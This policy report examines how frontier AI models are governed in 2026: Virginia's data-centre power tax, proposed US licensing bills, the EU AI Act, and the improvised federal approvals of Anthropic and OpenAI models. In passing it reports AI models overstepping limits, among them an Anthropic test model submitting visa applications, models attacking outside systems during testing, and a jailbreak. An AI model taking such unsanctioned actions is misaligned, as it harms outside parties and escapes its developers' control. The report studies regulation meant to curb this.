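In June 2026, Virginia adopted the first statewide US tax on data centres' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to the end of June 2028 (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million. The tax covers every data centre in the state, whether or not it trains frontier models.

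Virginia's tax on data center electricity is easy to collect because utilities already meter the electricity and can add a line to the bill. Operators who generate their own power report it and pay the state directly. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* notes that the tax does not exempt a company's own wind or solar power. The tax therefore doesn't track pollution or strain on the grid, let alone the risk from AI models.

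Virginia lawmakers adopted the electricity tax as a compromise after they considered ending a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* reports that this exemption saved the industry $1.9 billion in the 2025 financial year. The state can keep at most $600 million a year from the new tax, so data centres would still have a net saving of about $1.3 billion a year if the exemption stayed that large.

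The cap also weakens the tax as the industry grows. Revenue reaches the $600 million cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and the state refunds anything above that to operators in proportion to what they paid. Beyond that point, the industry's total payment stays the same however much electricity it uses.

The rate is probably too low to affect a frontier developer's plans. Even if the hypothetical developer's run used two billion kilowatt-hours, the tax would add $22 million, less than 1% of its $3 billion compute cost. A tax high enough to change those plans would give companies more reason to leave. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on data centres to push some computing to other states or countries unless governments act together. A defective model trained abroad could do the same harm and would be harder for American inspectors to examine.

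Taxes on sales are harder to escape, because customers stay where they are. A risk-rated charge could work the same way if companies owed it when they offered a model to American customers, wherever they had trained it. Officials would then have to rate foreign models too, with less access to the companies that made them.

Virginia's revenue is already helping to lower health insurance costs for 200,000 residents, according to Yancey (2026) in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*. Yancey warns that the state could develop an interest in seeing more data centres built. A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a similar conflict of interest, though Virginia depends on the industry's electricity use. The $600 million cap unintentionally limits the problem, because once the state reaches it, another data centre adds nothing to that fund.

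## Writing a licence for frontier models

A licence, unlike a compute tax, keeps a model off the market until an official approves it. How much protection this gives depends on details that get little public attention, such as who runs the tests, how long they have, and what happens after a refusal.

### Three bills and a European law

Laws can let officials stop a model through either a licence or a stop order. Under a licence, the developer needs approval before release, so the model stays off the market if officials do nothing. A stop order lets the developer release the model unless officials intervene.

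All three frontier AI bills before Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before each release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The models would be evaluated by independent verification organisations, which are private testing bodies under government oversight.

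The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, mainly because it also covers the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development.

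Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That clause was aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The revised bill, like the other two, lets stronger state laws stand. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

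The European Union can order a company to withdraw a frontier model, but developers don't need its approval to release one. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

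| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Revised bill | Law, with enforcement powers since August |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verifiers | The developer, with Commission checks |
| What a release requires | Official approval | Compliance with federal standards and no block | No block | No restriction by the Commission |
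| Limits on pace | None | Yes | None | None |

### What triggers the licence

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counted later substantial modifications as well as the first run. But as training methods improve, a later model may reach the same dangerous ability with far less computing power. The July version let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained below the threshold would have stayed outside the law until Congress acted. A licensing law should let the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it.

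The July version also based each developer's obligations on its finances. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending had to retain a verifier. This exempted smaller firms, but it would also have exempted a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold almost nothing, even if it used a very capable model for its own research. Spending alone would be a better test, since a company's sales are a weak indicator of what its models can do.

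Capability is closest to what a legislator cares about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. A practical licensing system would therefore use computing power to decide which developers must notify the regulator and submit to testing, and the test results to decide which models need approval. A model with no unusual ability in hacking, biology or acting on its own could then go on sale after a short notice period.

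The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, falls short of a licence because a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that tested badly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to an Energy Department programme before selling them. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that the programme's purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation.

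A licence also has to define when an updated model counts as a new one. Aviation shows the danger of letting major changes pass as updates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a variation on an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, which spared Boeing from meeting many newer requirements, even though the MAX had new engines and new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes. For AI, the test should be whether the updated model can do something dangerous that the approved version couldn't, however small the change looks to its makers.

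### Which step needs approval

The MONITOR Act's licence applies to release, so it would miss accidents during testing, such as Anthropic's. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering them because its evaluators would be inside the company and would test models before staff began using them. But their tests could also go wrong, so a licence should set conditions for testing itself, including isolated machines and live monitoring. A company could meet those conditions once to cover all its models, with inspectors checking from time to time.

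Europe's law has a gap at the same point, because it excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The law's duties to assess and reduce risks may cover some of what happens inside a company, but a developer could use the exclusion to argue that the Commission has no authority over an accident during early testing.

Requiring approval for training runs would let officials intervene earliest, but they would have almost nothing to judge because the model would not exist yet. The SAFE AI Act's limits on pace avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on predicting one model's behaviour. Limits on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on the growth of capabilities would be harder because the regulator would need a measure that developers could not easily manipulate. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight,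 which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on pace would also bind a developer's American rivals, which a separate licence for each model can't do, so the developer would lose fewer customers by slowing down. The limit would not cover foreign developers, and the closer they came to matching the American companies, the harder it would be to keep the limit in place.

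Publishing a model's weights deserves its own approval and a higher standard, because a regulator that approved it wrongly could not reverse the decision.

### Who runs the tests

No government has enough experts to test every frontier model thoroughly, so most licensing proposals share the work with private bodies. In *Check Before Launch*, the centre-left think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting and treats testing by CAISI and by private verifiers as its two strongest forms. Stan reported that senators drafting a separate bill in September were also divided over who would run the safety tests, with Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisting that developers work with government experts.

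The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known warning about letting a company do part of its regulator's work. The FAA lets Boeing employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf. It first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Meanwhile, Boeing had made a flight-control program called MCAS much more powerful without key FAA staff knowing. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft after a single sensor failed on each, and the crashes killed 346 people.

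Delegation did not cause the faulty design, and aircraft certified under the same system had been very safe. But the employees who represented the FAA also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The lesson for AI is that an outside body can do the routine testing, but the developer must report every change to a risky feature directly to the regulator, whose own experts decide whether to review it again.

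Independent verifiers would be separate companies, so they would be less tied to the developer than Boeing's staff were to Boeing, but they might still depend on the developer's money. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under that condition, a company couldn't openly pay for a favourable result, but it could still choose an easier evaluator the next year.

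In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

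An AI regulator could copy all of this by charging each developer a fee, assigning verifiers at random and repeating some of the tests. A handful of verifiers dealing with a handful of developers would get to know each other much better than Gujarat's auditors and plants did, so random assignment would be less effective and repeating the tests would matter more.

Government evaluators avoid the payment problem but create others. They would need access to extremely valuable secrets, and AI companies could hire the good ones away at several times their salary. Before Schiff introduced a bill that relies on private verifiers, he called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he described the idea as one of the most promising. A mixed system, with private verifiers for most tests and a small permanent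 government team inside each company, would let the regulator check on both.

### What counts as safe enough

The July FRONTIER Act directed verifiers to assess whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Medicines are held to a similar standard, but it suits frontier models poorly because a patient who takes a risky drug also gets the benefit, whereas much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never used it.

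Weighing a model's total benefits against its total risk also gives the wrong answer for the hypothetical developer. Suppose its model would bring $50 billion of benefits. The defect causes $10 billion of expected harm, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. But the company could prevent $9 billion of that harm with a $4 billion fix. A better standard would require the developer to make any fix that costs less than the harm it prevents, and would also set a level of risk that no benefit can justify.

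Requiring the danger to be imminent would raise the bar even further. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the proposal would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. The complaint is a little unfair, since any safety standard tolerates some risk and California's law already uses similar figures.

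The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The hypothetical model's expected harm is ten times Anthropic's threshold, but the harm has only a 2% chance of happening, and a court could well decide that it was not imminent. The July FRONTIER Act used a similar word for its emergency orders. Such a standard suits an emergency power that an official can use within hours, but not an ordinary licence, which is meant to get defects fixed while there is still time.

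Narrow standards protect developers from political demands. If a standard covers only specific dangers such as biological weapons, an official cannot honestly apply it to an unwelcome answer about tariffs. The list of dangers in Anthropic's draft is therefore worth keeping for a licence, with a lower threshold for the probability of harm.

### How long officials have

In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews of new medicines. The deadline later settled at ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA began to approve many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a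 deadline as for drugs approved at other times.

Withdrawals are rare, so that estimate is very uncertain, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff also disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and three other political scientists again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems. Haste may not fully explain the link, because difficult drugs also take longer to review. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to expect that a hard deadline will sometimes lead regulators to approve too hastily.

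Nuclear power shows what can happen when licensing is slow. NuScale, an American company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor design. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. The commission finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, about six years after the application. That November, NuScale and its first American customer cancelled their project because of rising costs. Licensing was only part of the expense, but the company could build nothing during those years.

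A six-year review would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Unlike reactor designs, which last for decades, a frontier model may be out of date before a regulator finishes reviewing it. Review has to start while the company is still training and testing the model, and the regulator should approve the testing methods in advance so that each new version needs only a short check.

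A legislator also has to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework because the government tester could not block a model, and the company could release it if the tester missed the deadline. If models were approved automatically once the deadline passed, a regulator could fail because it was short of staff. For example, a regulator that would otherwise catch 60% of defects would catch only 42% if it ran out of time on three models in ten.

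The FDA does not automatically approve a drug when it misses a deadline, and a licence for models that have shown dangerous abilities should work the same way. Developers would need some protection from officials who never decide. If the regulator missed a deadline, it could have to publish its reasons, and a judge could set a date for the decision. Models that passed the first tests could go ahead automatically, since a mistake would do much less harm.

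The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the ordinary safety standards would not apply until mid-2028.

### After a refusal

Officials need a graded set of responses, because a total ban is too drastic for most defects and they would hesitate to use it. They might limit a release to a small group of customers, switch off one capability, or require closer monitoring. The hypothetical developer should receive a short list of changes and a promise of a quick retest.

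The July FRONTIER Act described stop orders in unusual detail. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days. A final one would have required a written finding and lasted 90 days, continuing only after a fresh finding. The order had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

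The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting private verifiers, describes another arrangement in the Obernolte-Trahan legislation. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Leaving the decision to a judge protects better against political pressure but is slower, and a judge might struggle with a technical dispute. For a model that customers are already using, officials should be able to act first and defend the order in court within days.

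Whether a developer obeys a refusal depends on the size of the fine. The hypothetical developer gains $4 billion by releasing three months early, or about $44 million a day. The July version set a maximum fine of $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, or $0.9 billion over 90 days. A company fined for a single violation would still profit from releasing early, though the July version also made wilful violations a crime, and prison probably worries executives more than the fine. Fines in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill start at $1 million a day. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed $4 billion only for a company with yearly sales above about $133 billion, such as Google's parent.

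A licence can also give a company a reason to hide a defect. If the hypothetical developer fixes its defect voluntarily, it loses $4 billion. If it says nothing, it has a 60% chance of being caught and losing the same $4 billion, for an expected loss of $2.4 billion. To make disclosure the better choice, the law would need to add a penalty of about $2.7 billion for concealing a known defect. Protecting employees who report such defects would also help by raising the chance of discovery.

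### Ten models, one of them defective

The example so far has had only one model, which makes licensing look easier than it is. Suppose ten models reach the regulator, and one of them has the 2% defect. Fixing it makes society $5 billion better off, so a regulator that catches the defect 60% of the time benefits society by $3 billion on average.

The regulator will also make mistakes about the nine sound models. Each needless three-month hold costs $4 billion and prevents nothing.

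| Sound models held needlessly | Average cost of those holds | Gain from catching the defect | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $3bn | +$3bn |
| 5% | $1.8bn | $3bn | +$1.2bn |
| About 8% | $3bn | $3bn | $0 |
| 20% | $7.2bn | $3bn | −$4.2bn |

The gain remains only if the regulator holds back no more than about 8% of sound models, a demanding standard for tests that are still new. A better detection rate helps only a little. Even if the regulator caught the defect 90% of the time, it could hold back no more than 12.5% of sound models without losing the gain.

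Correcting errors quickly helps much more here than making the first decision more accurate. If a quick appeal ended each needless hold after two weeks, the cost would fall from $4 billion to about $0.6 billion, and the regulator could wrongly stop more than half of the sound models before doing more harm than good.

Routine delay is as expensive as a wrong refusal. If the licence made all ten companies wait an extra week, the total cost would be about $3.1 billion, slightly more than the whole gain, which is why the review should start before the model is ready. A narrower trigger also limits the cost of holding back sound models. If only one model in twenty were defective, the regulator could hold only about 4% of the sound ones before the cost exceeded the gain. If a capability test first narrowed the group to four models, one of them defective, the regulator could hold 25%.

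These numbers may make licensing look worse than it is. Some of the developer's lost profit would go to rivals, so the cost to society would be below $4 billion. The harm could also be far greater. If the disaster cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, a regulator that held every sound model for three months would still leave society about $16 billion better off. People who disagree about licensing often agree about how well officials would perform but differ on the size of the disaster.

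### Objections to licensing

Many opponents, and some supporters, point out that reliable safety tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology says the main requirements in OpenAI's framework rely on methods that nobody has developed. A standard that Congress wrote into law in 2027 might be outdated by 2028. Supporters of private verifiers respond that verifiers can adapt as testing improves. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, letting them improve their methods, and allowing the government to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that private verifiers adapt in a way "static rules never could".

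The history of drug regulation suggests that regulators can start before the science is settled. Congress required proof that drugs were effective in 1962, but the FDA did not define in detail what counted as an adequate trial until 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market each year by more than half, though other researchers think the decline had begun earlier. A cautious AI regulator could start with what inspectors can already check, such as whether test machines are isolated, model weights are secure and alarms work, and refuse a release only on evidence from tests that experts can repeat.

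Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer. An agency that deals with five companies every day comes to depend on them for information, and its staff may hope to work for them. All three bills also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which negotiated the government's stake in Intel and has dealt with US Steel under the golden share. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July version, notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new regulator's head. A secretary who wanted a friendlier decision could appoint someone likely to make it. Senate confirmation, a fixed term and published test results would make this harder. Moving the regulator out of the department would help more, although a new agency would take longer to set up.

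Small companies and open-source developers worry that licences protect the firms that already have them, and OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 strengthened this suspicion. Most start-ups could not afford a $500 million approval process like NuScale's. But a threshold set at a $3 billion training run would exempt nearly all of them, and a company that can afford the run can usually afford the tests. A sixth company would still spend more on getting a licence than the first five, which would already know the process. The regulator can reduce this advantage by publishing its tests and advising new applicants, as it would have to do for fairness anyway.

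Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed private certification instead of a government licence. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified would get some legal protection. Several bodies would compete, so good ideas could spread quickly and no single official could hold up a model for political reasons. If one certifier demanded that a model give a different answer about tariffs, for example, the developer could go to another.

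The company could also go to another certifier if the first one demanded the three-month fix. Competition weakens a certifier's refusal, whatever the reason for it, and Gujarat's auditors show that inspectors can be lenient when the inspected company picks them. Ball would have the government revoke a lax certifier's authorisation, but officials would often learn of the laxity only after an accident. Participation would also be optional, so the most reckless company could stay out. Competing certifiers therefore suit ordinary product faults better than catastrophic risks.

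In 2026 the administration already decides informally when some models may go on general sale, as the Center for American Progress describes in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some opponents of licensing want no approval system at all, but rejecting a statute would not by itself end this informal one. A statute would add a published standard, a deadline and review by a judge.

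## How the United States came to approve models without a licensing law, 2026

On its first day in office, in January 2025, the second Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule requiring AI companies to submit safety tests to the government. By the end of June 2026, officials were approving the first customers for a new OpenAI model, though Congress had passed no licensing law in the meantime. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes both the repeal and the approvals.

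The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would put new models through a review, which he compared to the FDA's evaluation of drugs, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Disagreement within the administration over how strict the review should be, and how far it should be mandatory, then delayed the order for weeks. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The version the president signed set the limit at 30 days.

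### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

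The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order puts no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last, so the wait before public release could be much longer than a month. The classified test measures only hacking ability. A model could be dangerous because of its knowledge of biology, or because it did not follow its users' instructions, and still fall outside the order.

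Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops agencies from using the section as their authority for a licence, though the White House later treated it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

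### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern with the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official, quoted by Axios, who said officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

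On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

Transformer argues that officials used export law in order to take Fable 5 off the market altogether. The unnamed official's remarks support that interpretation, because the official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The department has never publicly said that this was its purpose.

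Anthropic obeyed but complained that the government had not given specific details of its concern. It said the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the flaws, since it had just lost its two best products. But it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

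On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had to accept three conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. A dispute about two models therefore led to continuing duties for models that Anthropic had not yet built. The duties are so general that officials could easily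 claim a breach.

### Whether export law covers a model on a server

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Normally the department publishes its rules, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. An "is-informed" letter is a shortcut that lets the department privately tell one company that a particular activity needs a licence.

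Commerce had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it named no customer or country and covered every foreigner.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

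Lawyers doubted that these powers covered what the department had done, for several reasons:

- Remote use had not counted as an export. A customer of Fable 5 types a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The department's export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions are still on its website.
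- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that it lacks the power now, although Congress sometimes spells out powers that an agency already has.
- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item. Earlier AI export rules had covered a model's weights rather than the model itself.
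- The military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a ban on Canadians.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing military use. The firm also suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which the department was controlling the dangerous output of these two models rather than claiming power over AI models in general. A model that writes working attack code gives a foreign user more than ordinary access to software, but a licence limited to that output would have let a Canadian customer keep using Fable 5 for everything else.

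One such customer, Legion LegalTech, was an American legal software company that employed developers in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that the complaint also argued that no existing export category covered models hosted in the cloud.

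A week later the department withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case once it had its access back. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question. The department can use the same theory again, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it.

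### The request to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, before Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

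OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 to a limited group instead of the public. It sent officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the "long-term default" but called it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the highest danger level on its cyberattack scale. In trials against Firefox and Chrome, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but could not complete one. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials either used a lower threshold than OpenAI or did not trust its tests. They published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell which.

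CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios in a statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

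### A private framework and a public accord

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the deadline set by the June order. On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and they agreed on a framework that the government did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They could hardly prepare for a review without knowing what it involved.

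The September accord was much more open, because Trump posted all of it on Truth Social. It also covered more of the development process than the June measures. According to Mascellino, the signatories promised to monitor models during training as well as after release, watch for biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that their models do not hack outside systems in unintended ways. But the companies would do most of this themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

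On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of officials that he set up in early October to deal with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Congress has given it no authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

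The group first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The group's leaders then warned every company that late reporting of incidents and poor corrective action "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

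*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the SI Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The SI Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises, including 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors. The White House posted the list on X that evening.

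Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no standard to check the controls against. The SI Force could use the six weeks between the auditors' deadline and the end of its own 120 days to write a common standard, because otherwise each auditor will judge a company by rules that the company wrote.

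### How the improvised system performs on the five tests

The administration used four quite different instruments in 2026, and only one of them was legally binding.

| | June letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 request | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions influenced | Release, and use by foreign staff | Release, and choice of first customers | Release | Training, testing and release |
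| Timing | Three days after the announcement | Before release | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Minimum standards due 31 January 2027 |
| Information officials get | Their own assessment, unpublished | CAISI's tests, with company experts on hand | Direct access to the model | Incident reports, once the system exists |
| Binding? | Yes | Not formally | No | No |
| Who exercises it | Commerce Secretary | White House offices and the Commerce Department | Security and cyber agencies | The companies, with the SI Force watching |

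Speed was the system's great strength. Commerce acted within three days of the announcement, and its letter bound a company that had refused a request, which a voluntary framework could not have done. If officials learned that a defect in the hypothetical developer's model let users turn it into a hacking tool, they could probably keep the model off the market until the company fixed the defect.

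Almost everything else depended on luck. The letter followed a tip from another company rather than a routine test. It dealt with people misusing a model, but not with models attacking outside systems during a company's own tests. Anthropic began to disclose such attacks a month after the controls ended. The June order's test of hacking ability would not have measured the recklessness behind them.

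The secrecy would matter most if an official wanted something other than safety. An official who wanted the hypothetical developer's model to answer differently about tariffs, for example, could hold it back with a letter that cited national security and gave no details. At $44 million a day, an order as long as Anthropic's would cost the company about $0.8 billion, and it might end before a judge saw it. The company would have a strong reason to change the answer quietly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes secret demands about content as a danger but does not report that any official has made one.

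A published standard would make such a demand harder to disguise, but publishing the exact test for dangerous hacking ability might help attackers. The government could instead publish the categories of danger, the deadlines and its written reasons, and keep the test questions secret.

### Caution or retaliation

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, gave the fullest official account at a House hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny the report about Amazon's chief executive. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Other departments did not review the letter, and Kessler said they did not need to.

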